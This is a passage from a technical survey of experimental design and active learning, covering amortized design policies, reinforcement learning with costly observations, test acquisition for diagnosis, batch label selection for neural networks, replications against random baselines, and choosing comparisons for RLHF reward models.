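| Two sources, 30 measurements | 7.77 | 10.97 | 11.73 |
| Comparing baskets of goods, 10 questions | 9.55 | 10.77 | 13.97 |
| Predators and prey, 10 experiments | 4.52 | not applicable | 4.46 |

The largest gain was on the second problem, where participants rate how much they prefer one basket to another on a sliding scale. Most pairs of baskets get a rating at one end of the scale, so small changes to the baskets have no effect and the gradients for training are small. DAD's policies kept to baskets near the middle of the range, while the reinforcement learner used the whole range. The reinforcement learner's lower bound on this problem was above DAD's upper bound of 13.37. It did as well as before when Blau and colleagues withheld the simulator's gradients, which DAD needs.

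On the two-source problem, DAD's upper bound was 12.38, so its true score may be close to the reinforcement learner's. These figures are also hard to compare across papers. Random measurement scored 1.6 nats in this study and 8.3 in Foster and colleagues' version of the same task, presumably because the two studies drew random positions differently.

In the third problem, each design is a whole number of prey, and the aim is to learn how fast predators attack and eat them. Planning ahead gained nothing there. Blau and colleagues suggest that the policy's summary of the history may lose information, or that greedy selection may already be close to the best possible. The trained policy chose each experiment in 1.5 milliseconds, while the greedy method took 81 seconds. That difference hardly matters when an experiment lasts a day, but it does when the experimenter has to respond at once or repeat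 the procedure with thousands of people. Training takes far longer. It averaged between 9 and 30 hours per policy in tests of five reinforcement-learning algorithms in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025). *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of the same kind to train language models.

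### Adjusting the plan during the experiment

A policy trained in advance has to work for every history that might occur, although only one will. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrains the policy partway through. It runs the first few experiments with an ordinary DAD policy, fits a posterior to the real outcomes, trains the policy a little more on simulations that start from that posterior, and uses the updated policy for the remaining experiments. This is sound because the total information is the sum of what the early and late steps provide, so once the early outcomes are known, the best policy for the remaining steps depends only on the history.

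In an experiment on whether people prefer money now or later, DAD gained 4.78 nats of information over 20 questions. Retraining after ten questions, with 1% of the original amount of training, raised this to 6.71. In a search for one source with ten measurements, retraining raised the gain from 7.04 to 7.76 nats. Retraining worked best just past the midpoint, when there was enough data to learn from and enough experiments left to benefit. About a minute of computing improved results significantly.

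The basket problem also shows that a policy trained in advance can do worse than greedy selection. DAD's lower bound was 10.18, against 13.33 for a greedy method and 13.88 for Step-DAD. The last two are within each other's error margins, because the step methods took so much computation to evaluate that Hedman and colleagues used only 16 simulated histories.

A constraint that appears after training is harder to handle. A sensor may be able to move only a short distance between measurements, or a project's money may run low. Removing the forbidden designs from a trained policy's options forces it into histories that it never met in training. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, handle such constraints with a method called COPEx, which plans afresh at each step:

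1. Start from the current posterior, which a pretrained network estimates almost instantly.
2. Propose a design, simulate one or two possible outcomes, propose a next design for each, and continue for $H$ further steps, so that the possibilities form a tree.
3. Adjust all the designs in the tree together to maximise the expected information, subject to the limits on movement and spending.
4. Run only the first design, observe the real outcome, and build a new tree.

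A policy trained without constraints supplies the tree's initial designs. In the task of locating a source, one tree initialized this way did better than ten trees initialized at random, and took much less time.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on the basket problem with a limit on how much the baskets could change in total, because abrupt changes confuse participants. The table shows the information gained before the budget ran out, for two budget sizes.

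| Method | Budget 100 (nats) | Budget 150 (nats) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, no lookahead | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 |
| COPEx, one step ahead | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 |
| COPEx, three steps ahead | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 |
| Blau and colleagues' reinforcement learner | 4.93 | 4.98 | 0.002 |
| Greedy selection, recomputed | 2.18 | 2.54 | 106 |

Planning three steps ahead did worse than planning one step ahead. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's errors in estimating the posterior accumulate down the tree, so longer plans depend on less reliable beliefs. The tree also grows exponentially with depth. In another test, on learning an unknown function, lookahead clearly helped with a budget of about ten measurements but not with about twenty. With twenty, the budget limit affected only the last few choices.

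### When the real system differs from the simulator

Hedman and colleagues point out that a policy trained on simulations depends on the model both to generate its training histories and to define how much information each one contains. They tested the effect of a wrong model by drawing the true location of a source from a different distribution than the one used in training. As the two distributions grew further apart, the information DAD gained fell to roughly zero. Step-DAD's gain also fell but stayed above zero, because the real outcomes had corrected its starting beliefs.

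The damage varies with the kind of mismatch. Barlas and Salako trained policies to find two sources, then tested them on one to five. With two sources, the algorithm that Blau and colleagues had used gained 4.2 nats more than random measurement. With five, its lead was 0.7 nats. When they changed a setting in the likelihood for the basket problem, the lead over random questions stayed at about 2.6 nats. The algorithm that did best on the training problem wasn't always the best on the altered ones.

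Retraining on real outcomes can correct a wrong prior, but it still relies on the likelihood, and a plan with linked steps relies on more of the likelihood than a greedy one does. Suppose the instrument's wiring changes at random each time it is switched on, but the owner plans with a model in which the wiring is permanent. Calibrating and then reading now gives no information, yet the owner calculates a posterior of 100% for one state, which is the wrong state half the time. Two runs of test B would still have given 0.219 bits. A second calibration would expose the mistake half the time by contradicting the first. But under the model its result is certain in advance, so its expected information is zero, and the owner would never choose it by planning with that model, however many steps ahead the plan looked.

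## Agents that pay to observe

Some agents have a task to finish, such as curing a patient or landing a spacecraft, and a measurement helps them only if it leads to better actions. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor examining a skin blemish that might be cancerous. Looking at the blemish and touching it takes almost no time or money, but a laboratory analysis takes more of both, so the doctor has to judge whether it would improve the choice of treatment.

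They call this problem active-measure reinforcement learning. It is a Markov decision process in which each action has two parts. At step $t$ the agent picks a control action $a_t$, which changes the state of the world, and a measurement choice $m_t$. If it measures, it pays a price $c$ and sees the new state exactly. If it doesn't, it pays nothing and has to choose its next action using its own estimate of the state. The agent tries to maximise the costed return:

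$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t, a_t) - C(m_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $C(m_t)$ is $c$ or zero, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### One episode

Bellinger and colleagues' simplest test is a row of 11 positions. The agent starts at position 0, moves left or right, and earns 1 on reaching position 10. Each measurement subtracts 0.05 from its reward. The agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each combination of move and measurement choice in each position, and a second table that counts where each move led when it measured the result. The combinations that include measuring start with slightly higher estimates, so a new agent measures often.

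In an early episode, the agent moves right from 0, gives up 0.05 in reward to measure its position, and records that it is at 1. Measuring after every move on the direct route to the end would use up 0.50, half the reward for arriving. In a later episode, the agent moves right from 0 without measuring. In its records, this move has always led to 1, so it assumes it is at 1 and chooses its next move from there. Within 30 episodes, the agent had replaced all its measurements with estimates.

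If the world reverses one move in ten at random, an agent that moves right five times without observing has a 59% chance of being where it expects. A trained agent still has no reason to observe, because moving right is best in every position.

The savings were smaller in larger tasks. In a grid of 64 squares with holes to avoid, the agent made 10.5 measurements per episode, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary agent that measured after every step. But it took 18.5 steps instead of 14.0. In a simulated taxi task, it measured 12.1 times in 15.3 steps.

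### Raising the price

*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) adapted the problem for standard neural-network agents. When the agent doesn't measure, it receives the last state it measured, flagged as out of date. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200 steps.

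| Price per measurement | Return if always measuring | Return of the trained agent | Steps measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | all |
| 0.1 | 180 | 190 | every second |
| 0.2 | 160 | 180 | every second |
| 0.3 | 140 | 170 | every second |

Introducing a measurement cost halved how often the agent measured, but tripling that cost had no further effect. Its lack of memory limited it, because it receives the same old state and the same flag after one unobserved step as after three, so it can't tell how long it has gone without measuring. An agent with memory built into its network needed only a few measurements per episode, and its advantage grew as the cost rose. But its results varied a lot between training runs, especially on harder tasks.

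*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) describes an agent that chooses both an action and how many times to repeat it before measuring again. On the pole-balancing task, the best policy repeated each action three times, so it made about 70 decisions in 200 steps. During training, the new agent averaged 1.27 unobserved steps per measurement, compared with 0.37 for the 2021 method. On a simulated lunar landing, the averages were 1.56 and 0.33.

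The older method measured less on one task, swinging a jointed arm above a line. It often stopped measuring towards the end of an episode, when it estimated that it was on course. If that estimate was wrong, the episode could run much longer than necessary. In the video game Pong, it stopped measuring once it expected to win the point, and generally lost the point if it was wrong. The newer agent can't stop measuring altogether because every series of repeated actions ends with a measurement.

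These experiments gave the agents a bonus for each unobserved step instead of penalizing each measurement, which can distort the comparison. On the lunar landing task, the older agent got a slightly higher total score only because it took longer to land and so collected more bonuses.

### Act first, then decide whether to look

In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) found a flaw in the 2020 agent. The agent updates the values of "act and look" and "act without looking" together, from the same reward and next state, so the measurement cost always leaves "act and look" with the lower value. Once trained, the agent never looks. This does no harm when every move has a predictable result, but it can hurt performance when moves are unpredictable.

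Their heuristic chooses the control action first, as if the agent will know the state exactly from the next step onwards. It then calculates the value of measuring:

$$\mathrm{MV} = -c + \gamma \sum_{s} b'(s)\Big[\max_{a} Q(s, a) - Q(s, a_b)\Big]$$

Here $b'(s)$ is the probability that the next state is $s$, $Q(s, a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in that state, and $a_b$ is the best action for an agent that hasn't looked. Suppose the next state calls for one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Without looking, the agent earns 0.8 on average. If it looks, it earns $1 - c$, so looking is worthwhile when $c$ is less than 0.2. The net gain from looking, $0.2 - c$, is the expected value of sample information for a perfect measurement minus the cost of the measurement.

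Krale and colleagues tested the method on a small game. From the start, one move leads to a good state 80% of the time and to a bad state otherwise. Repeating that move ends the game, with a reward of 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one. A different move returns the agent to the start. An agent that never observes its state earns 0.8 on average. If each observation subtracts $c$ from the reward, an agent that observes after the first move, and returns to the start whenever it is in the bad state, makes 1.25 observations and earns $1 - 1.25c$ on average. Observing is therefore better when $c$ is below 0.16.

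| Price | Best possible return | Act-then-measure: return | Act-then-measure: looks | 2020 agent: return | 2020 agent: looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0 |

The returns are averages over a limited number of games, so one can be slightly above the best possible. At some measurement costs just below 0.16, every method had stopped looking. On a 16-square grid where half of all moves went two squares instead of one, two versions of act-then-measure had returns of 0.75 and 0.65. The 2020 agent and a general-purpose planner, neither of which looked at all, had returns of 0.41 and 0.40.

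The heuristic's loss, compared with the best policy, is at most the cost of measuring at every step. This is because an agent that always measures would choose the same control actions, and the heuristic's rule for measuring does at least as well as always measuring. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With the measurement cost of 0.05 and discount factor of 0.95 that Krale and colleagues used on the grid, the loss could be up to 1, which is the whole reward for reaching the goal. The heuristic does worst when one route needs no measurements and another is very slightly better, but only for an agent that measures at every step, because it takes the second route.

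In medicine, the choice of treatment may affect how much the doctor learns. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, give each action its own probability of revealing the state. Each time the agent sees the state, it can commit to a sequence of actions to follow until it sees the state again. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they designed an algorithm whose regret grows at the same rate as the known rate for agents that always see the state. Regret here is measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation.

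### Measurements that do harm later

HeartSteps is a digital program that sends people suggestions to go for a walk. A survey can reveal how committed a user is to being active, but too many surveys make users less engaged, and later suggestions then work less well. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, therefore let a measurement change the future state instead of charging a fee for it. Let $b$ be the agent's probabilities for the hidden state $u$, and let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the best value obtainable from then on, with and without having sent a survey. The advantage of measuring is

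$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[V_1(u) - V_0(u)\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_b\big[V_0(u)\big] - V_0(b)\Big)$$

The first term is the delayed effect of the survey on the user. The second is the benefit of knowing the state when choosing the next action, which is never negative because the agent could ignore what it learned. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the second term is 0.2, so the agent should not send a survey that reduces the value of everything that follows by 0.25.

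When part of the state always stays hidden, the number of trials an agent needs to learn can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Gao and colleagues proved that the option to measure reduces this to polynomial growth if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the reward depends only on what the agent always sees. The theorem doesn't cover their own test on HeartSteps, where the reward is the user's commitment, which the agent doesn't always see.

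That test used simulations built from the records of 42 participants. Each day, the agent decided whether to send a survey and whether to suggest a walk. When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent them did best, and one that chose when to send them came close. When surveys did slight harm and the user's commitment had enough influence on which action was best, the choosing agent did significantly better than agents that always or never sent them. With greater harm, never sending surveys was best, because the choosing agent lost reward while learning about the harm. Never sending them worked much less well when the agent also lacked information available without a survey, such as how often the user was active without prompting.

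### Paying to see the reward

In other problems the agent can see the state but not the reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that receives a reward for every action but learns its size only if it pays for a query. The rewards might be patients' outcomes in a clinical trial, which take expensive medical tests to measure, or a person's judgement of how well the agent did. Gao and colleagues point out that the agent eventually stops querying rewards, because its estimates of the average rewards keep improving. An agent that pays to see the state may have to keep looking forever, because the state keeps changing at random.

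With a fixed set of options and a known number of rounds, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query knows no more in the next round and has fewer rounds left to use an answer, so a query that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later.

An agent that considers one observation at a time can stop observing too early. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers to serve, and each satisfied customer is worth 1. Service A satisfies 70% of customers. Service B satisfies either 80% or 40%, with equal probability, so 60% on average. Asking a customer whether they were satisfied costs 0.5. One satisfied customer would raise B's expected rate only to 67%, still below A's, so a company that considers one question at a time never asks. If it instead gave B to the first 20 customers, asked all of them, and then used B for the rest if at least 13 were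 satisfied and A otherwise, it would come out about 32 ahead on average of using A throughout, after paying 10 for the questions.

Even this plan gives up on B about 3% of the time when B is the better service, and the company then never finds out. Accepting that risk is rational once further questions would cost more than the company is likely to gain from them.

Krueger and colleagues' own rule looks more than one query ahead by estimating how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. It keeps querying while the cost of those queries is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more dependable across low and high query costs.

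Paying to see rewards also makes the problem harder in the worst case. The worst-case loss over $n$ rounds grows like $n^{1/2}$ when rewards are free to see and like $n^{2/3}$ when the agent must pay to see them. For 10,000 rounds, these rates give 100 and 464, before constant multipliers. The gap arises because choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little reward, but each observation still costs the full price.

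Observing a reward is not worthwhile if it can't affect any choice. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so an agent has no reason to observe the reward there. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) compares two sets of paths. If the paths divide only near the end, the agent should observe only the rewards at the fork. If they divide at the start, every reward along the way affects the first choice, so all of them are worth observing.

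### Buying tests for one patient

A doctor who orders tests one at a time to reach a diagnosis faces a similar choice. Machine learning researchers call this active feature acquisition. Unlike active learning, it obtains missing inputs for a single case, usually with a model that is already trained.

*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* analyses a simple rule that scores each remaining test by its expected information gain about the diagnosis minus $\lambda$ times its price. The program repeatedly orders the highest-scoring test it can afford and updates its probabilities, stopping when no affordable test has a positive score. Like other one-step rules, the rule never orders two tests that are informative only in combination.

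The paper tested the rule on 202,971 hospital admissions with 21 possible conditions, where a full set of tests cost about $409. With a limit of $30 per patient, the rule spent $27 on average and picked the right condition 26.5% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the next-best method. Seven of the nine established methods stopped on their own in at least 87% of cases, most of them after ordering almost no tests. This may be because, with so many possible conditions, a single test provides too little information to justify its cost, but the paper didn't check this. The methods had also not been tuned for the task. The rule could order any test recorded during the patient's stay, including some that would not have been available to a doctor deciding early.

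Stopping early saved money but sometimes reduced accuracy. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the rule spent $22 of a possible $74 and scored 0.625 on an averaged F-measure, compared with 0.671 for buying every test.

A hospital can cap the cost of each patient's tests or only the average cost per patient. Suppose the cap is $20. One set of tests costs $10 and yields 0.4 bits of information, another costs $30 and yields 0.8 bits, and the two together yield 0.9 bits. If the cap applies to each patient, everyone gets the $10 set, for 0.4 bits. If it applies only to the average, the hospital can randomly give half the patients one set and half the other, for an average of 0.6 bits. Identical patients would then get different tests, which the hospital might not accept.

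The penalty $\lambda$ is exact only when the budget limits average spending per patient. At 0.02 bits per dollar, both sets score 0.2. With a slightly higher $\lambda$ every patient gets the cheap set, and with a slightly lower one every patient gets the $30 set, so no penalty makes the program spend $20 on each patient. For plans fixed in advance, the paper proves that having to meet the budget only on average gains at most the difference in value between the best plans on either side of the budget, which is 0.4 bits in this example.

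It also derives a limit on how far the rule can fall short of the best policy with a per-patient cap. The limit is $\lambda$ times the average unspent budget, plus the rule's loss from choosing one test at a time. That loss averaged only 0.006 nats in 4,000 small problems solved exactly, but it was too hard to compute for the hospital data.

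## Choosing labels in batches for neural networks

Most of the selection rules so far need a model that can reliably measure its own uncertainty, and they update that model after every outcome. Both are difficult with neural networks. A network that classifies images usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. These numbers come from a single set of weights, the same weakness that let Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's single network miss a whole triangle. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider softmax outputs a poor proxy for uncertainty.

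Retraining after every label is impractical too. An image network needs a full training run each time, and Sener and Savarese point out that a single extra label has no statistically significant effect on it. Retraining also wastes experts' time. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) describe a specialist labelling one MRI scan, and another having to wait for the model to retrain before labelling the next. Programs therefore send out batches of about ten to several thousand examples, and choose each batch before seeing any of its labels.

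### Disagreement between versions of a network

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced the BALD score for Gaussian processes. For a neural network with weights $w$, the score of an unlabelled example $x$ is

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_{p(w)}\,p(y \mid x, w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(w)}\,H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]$$

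The first term is the entropy of the average prediction over all plausible sets of weights, and the second is the average entropy of their separate predictions. This is the second form of the EIG, with the weights as the hypothesis.

Suppose two networks fit the labels so far equally well. For one photograph, the first gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Their average prediction, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The score is the difference, 0.531 bits. For a blurred photograph to which both networks give 0.5, the score is 0, as it was for the texts that annotators labelled more or less at random.

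Because the two forms of the EIG are equal, the label for the first photograph also removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty about which network is right. Computing this reduction directly would require an update for every candidate and every possible label, or 100,000 updates for 10,000 images and ten classes. The BALD formula needs only the predictions of the current networks.

Those networks often come from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that leaving dropout on during prediction gives approximate draws from the posterior over weights. A program can therefore run each image through one trained network 10 to 100 times and treat the results as a committee, though the draws are noisy. Bickford Smith and colleagues also note that BALD assumes a network learns from new labels by Bayesian updating, but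 people often use it with networks that don't.

### Why the highest scores make a poor batch

The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the examples with the highest BALD scores. Suppose there are four equally probable networks. Two are certain that photograph 1 shows a cat, and two are certain that it doesn't. Photograph 2 is a near-copy of photograph 1 and gets the same predictions. For photograph 3, one network from each pair gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1.

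| Batch | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | Information from both labels together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Photographs 1 and 3 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Adding up the scores favours the first batch, although its second label only repeats the first. Kirsch and colleagues' method, BatchBALD, scores the labels of a batch together:

$$H[y_1, \dots, y_b] - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{p(w)}\,H[y_i \mid x_i, w]$$

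The program starts with the example that has the highest BALD score. It then repeatedly adds whichever remaining example gives the enlarged batch the highest joint score, until the batch is full. Joint information has diminishing returns, so this greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible batch's score.

The first term is hard to compute, because a batch of ten images with ten classes has ten billion possible combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues counted every combination for roughly the first four images and estimated the rest from 10,000 random samples. The amount of computation limits BatchBALD to small batches, so Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) developed an approximation that needs less of it in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*.

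On handwritten digits labeled in batches of ten, BatchBALD took a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while picking the ten digits with the highest BALD scores took 250. When Kirsch and colleagues added two slightly noisy copies of every digit to the pool, picking the highest BALD scores did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD was unaffected. On a harder dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random choice but BALD did not.

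### Covering the pool

Sener and Savarese ignored uncertainty altogether and looked for a core-set, a small set of examples on which a model learns nearly as much as it would from the whole pool. They proved that if every image in the pool is within a distance $\delta$ of a labelled one, the average loss over the pool is at most a constant times $\delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The proof assumes that the network fits its labelled examples perfectly and that class probabilities change smoothly from one image to another. A new label improves this bound only if it reduces $\delta$, so their method spreads the labels out:

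1. Represent each image by the activations of the network's last fully connected layer.
2. Find the distance from each unlabelled image to the nearest labelled one.
3. Add the image with the largest such distance to the batch, and from then on treat it as labelled.
4. Repeat until the batch is full.

The resulting $\delta$ is at most twice the smallest possible. A slower search that came closer to the minimum improved accuracy slightly.

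They tested the method on images of house numbers and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. It beat every alternative, and random choice beat the uncertainty-based rules. Random choice even beat a rule that used the true labels to favour images on which the current network had a large loss. A plot showed that this rule's choices left much of the pool uncovered, so better estimates of uncertainty alone would not have solved the problem.

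### Spreading out the updates

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combined uncertainty and variety in a method called BADGE:

1. For each unlabelled example, take the network's most likely label and treat it as correct.
2. Calculate the gradient for that label, which shows how training on it would change the weights of the last layer.
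3. Pick one example at random.
4. Draw each further example with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.
5. Buy the labels, and retrain from scratch.

With two classes, the gradient's length is proportional to $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely label. This factor is 0.71 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.014 at $p = 0.99$. Examples with confident predictions have gradients close to zero, and therefore to each other, so the method seldom picks more than a few of them. Near-copies of an uncertain example also have nearly equal gradients, so once the method chooses one, it is unlikely to choose the others. Ash and colleagues proved that the guessed label gives the shortest gradient of any label, so that gradient's length is a lower limit on how strongly the true label would affect the last layer.

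The BADGE paper compared seven methods in 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. BADGE generally did at least as well as the best alternative. Core-set selection often did worse than random choice on complex data when the network had no convolutional layers, because distances between its activations meant little. Margin sampling, which picks examples whose two most likely labels have similar probabilities, matched BADGE in batches of 100 or 1,000 but fell behind in batches of 10,000. In many cases, choosing varied examples was more useful early in training, and choosing examples the network was uncertain about was more useful later.

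### Replications against random choice

Ash and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly distorting training images to add variety. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this matters. Without augmentation, every active method on CIFAR-10 beat random choice, the best by 3.2 percentage points. With it, all methods were much more accurate, and the active ones were within 0.4 points of each other.

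They also tried semi-supervised learning, which trains on the unlabelled images too, for example by penalising a network whose prediction changes when the image is distorted. With 5,000 random labels, it did almost as well as the active methods did with 20,000 chosen ones. Choosing the labels instead of picking them at random improved semi-supervised learning by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the same selection rule at best roughly matched random choice.

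Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, ran each method 25 times and found that none differed significantly from random choice. The standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2.5 points, so a lead of a point or two in a few runs may be luck. Earlier studies had also used weak baselines. In two of them, including Sener and Savarese's, random choice reached about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images labelled. It reached 77% in Munjal and colleagues' tests, and 86% after they added random distortions and averaged the weights from several points in training.

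The table shows how one small advantage disappeared when the training method changed. It gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images labelled, where a different network had selected the labelled images. VAAL picks images that, according to a second network, least resemble the labelled ones.

| Training method | Random | Core-set | VAAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser | 74.1 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
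| SGD optimiser | 80.1 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| SGD, with distortions and weight averaging | 84.8 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| Adam, with distortions and weight averaging | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.6 |

In experiments by Munjal and colleagues, better training raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points, while choosing which images to label raised it by at most 1.6. They conclude that most of the gains reported for active learning came from poorly regularised networks. Their evidence comes mainly from two small image collections. On the much larger ImageNet, two active methods beat random choice by about 0.4 points with a quarter of the images labelled, in a single run. *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (2021) reports that popular methods did worse than random choice in some settings, and describes a new method that matched it in all of them.

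Using too few runs can also make a good method look worse than random choice. In an example from *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024), margin sampling beat random choice on average over 100 runs but sometimes appeared worse in samples of only three or five of those runs. Software errors can also distort comparisons. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) had to replace parts of BADGE in a widely available library because the implementation was wrong.

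Whether a method beats random selection also depends on how the random baseline is drawn. *nnActive* (2025) tested eight selection methods on outlining structures in 3D medical scans, using four datasets and three sizes of label budget. Each method significantly beat plain random choice at more than 37% of the budgets. But most of a scan is background, and random patches contained the fewest voxels (3D pixels) from the structures of interest. None of the eight methods reliably beat a random baseline that took a share of its patches from those structures. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) describes a newer method that reliably beats this stronger baseline.

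In some fields, active learning still gives large gains when the model is pretrained. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) concerns models that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. When the training data were chosen at random, pretraining reduced the force error from 143 to 112 meV per ångström. With the best selection rule, the pretrained model's error was 46 meV per ångström.

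Better batch selection may also improve image classifiers more than current methods do. *BoSS* (2026) builds an oracle that tries the batches proposed by several strategies and uses the true labels to keep the best one. On ImageNet, with features from a pretrained network, the oracle beat random choice by about twice as much as the best real strategy did.

### When labels are few

Choosing uncertain examples helps least at the start, when a learner has few labels. Mittal and colleagues tested methods with 250 labels a round on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100, and none consistently beat random choice. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) went lower, to between one and ten labels per class in each round, and the usual methods again did no better than random choice, or worse. TypiClust, a method that labels typical examples, beat them all by a large margin. It takes features from a network trained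 without labels and groups the pool into clusters. Then, in each of the largest clusters that have no label yet, it labels the example whose neighbours are closest to it.

A simple model shows why the best strategy changes as labels accumulate. Suppose 90% of a pool consists of ordinary images and 10% of odd ones, and the error on each kind falls by a factor of $e$ for every ten labels of that kind. The first label for an ordinary image then reduces the total error nine times as much as the first for an odd one, because there are nine times as many ordinary images. Random labelling picks mostly ordinary images, so the benefit of labelling another one falls faster, and after about 27 labels in total an odd image becomes the better choice.

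The turning point depends on the task, so a learner needs a way to find it. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) gives a test that needs only the labels already collected and a few extra training runs. In separate runs, the test removes a small number of typical, atypical or random examples from the training set and retrains the model. If removing atypical examples lowers accuracy less than removing random ones, and removing typical examples lowers it more, the learner should keep labelling typical examples. If the pattern is reversed, the learner should switch to a method such as BADGE.

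### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models buy a different kind of label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

and the language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. Houlsby and colleagues had already extended BALD to such comparisons by treating each pair as a single input. If two plausible reward models put $r_1 - r_2$ at 2.2 and −2.2, they give the first response a 90% and a 10% chance of winning, and the comparison is worth 0.531 bits.

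The choice of annotator also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a rationality parameter, which multiplies the difference in scores. For an annotator with half the rationality parameter, the 90% chance becomes 75%, and the same comparison provides only 0.189 bits of information. The paper also warns that classical design criteria rely on local approximations to the reward model, whose quality nobody has fully studied for deep networks.

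According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method already selected the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of RLHF trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels. Their method also updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive and adds a small positive nudge to each reward signal, so the tenfold saving isn't due to the choice of comparisons alone.

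Direct comparisons with random choice have given mixed results. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found significant gains from adaptive selection when few annotations were available. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that first selected prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then filtered the response pairs by the difference in their reward scores. With equal budgets, this method did not consistently do better than random choice. One possible reason is that a strong pretrained model already generates varied and relevant responses, so even a random pair is reasonably good to compare.

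## Wrong models and unrepresentative data

A random sample resembles the population it comes from and eventually includes every kind of input, regardless of the learner's current model. A learner that selects its own data loses both advantages. Even with unlimited labels, it can end up with a worse model than it would have if it had labeled randomly chosen inputs.

### A group the learner never asks about

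*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with four groups of inputs along a line. The learner must place one cut-off and classifies everything to its right as positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | positive |

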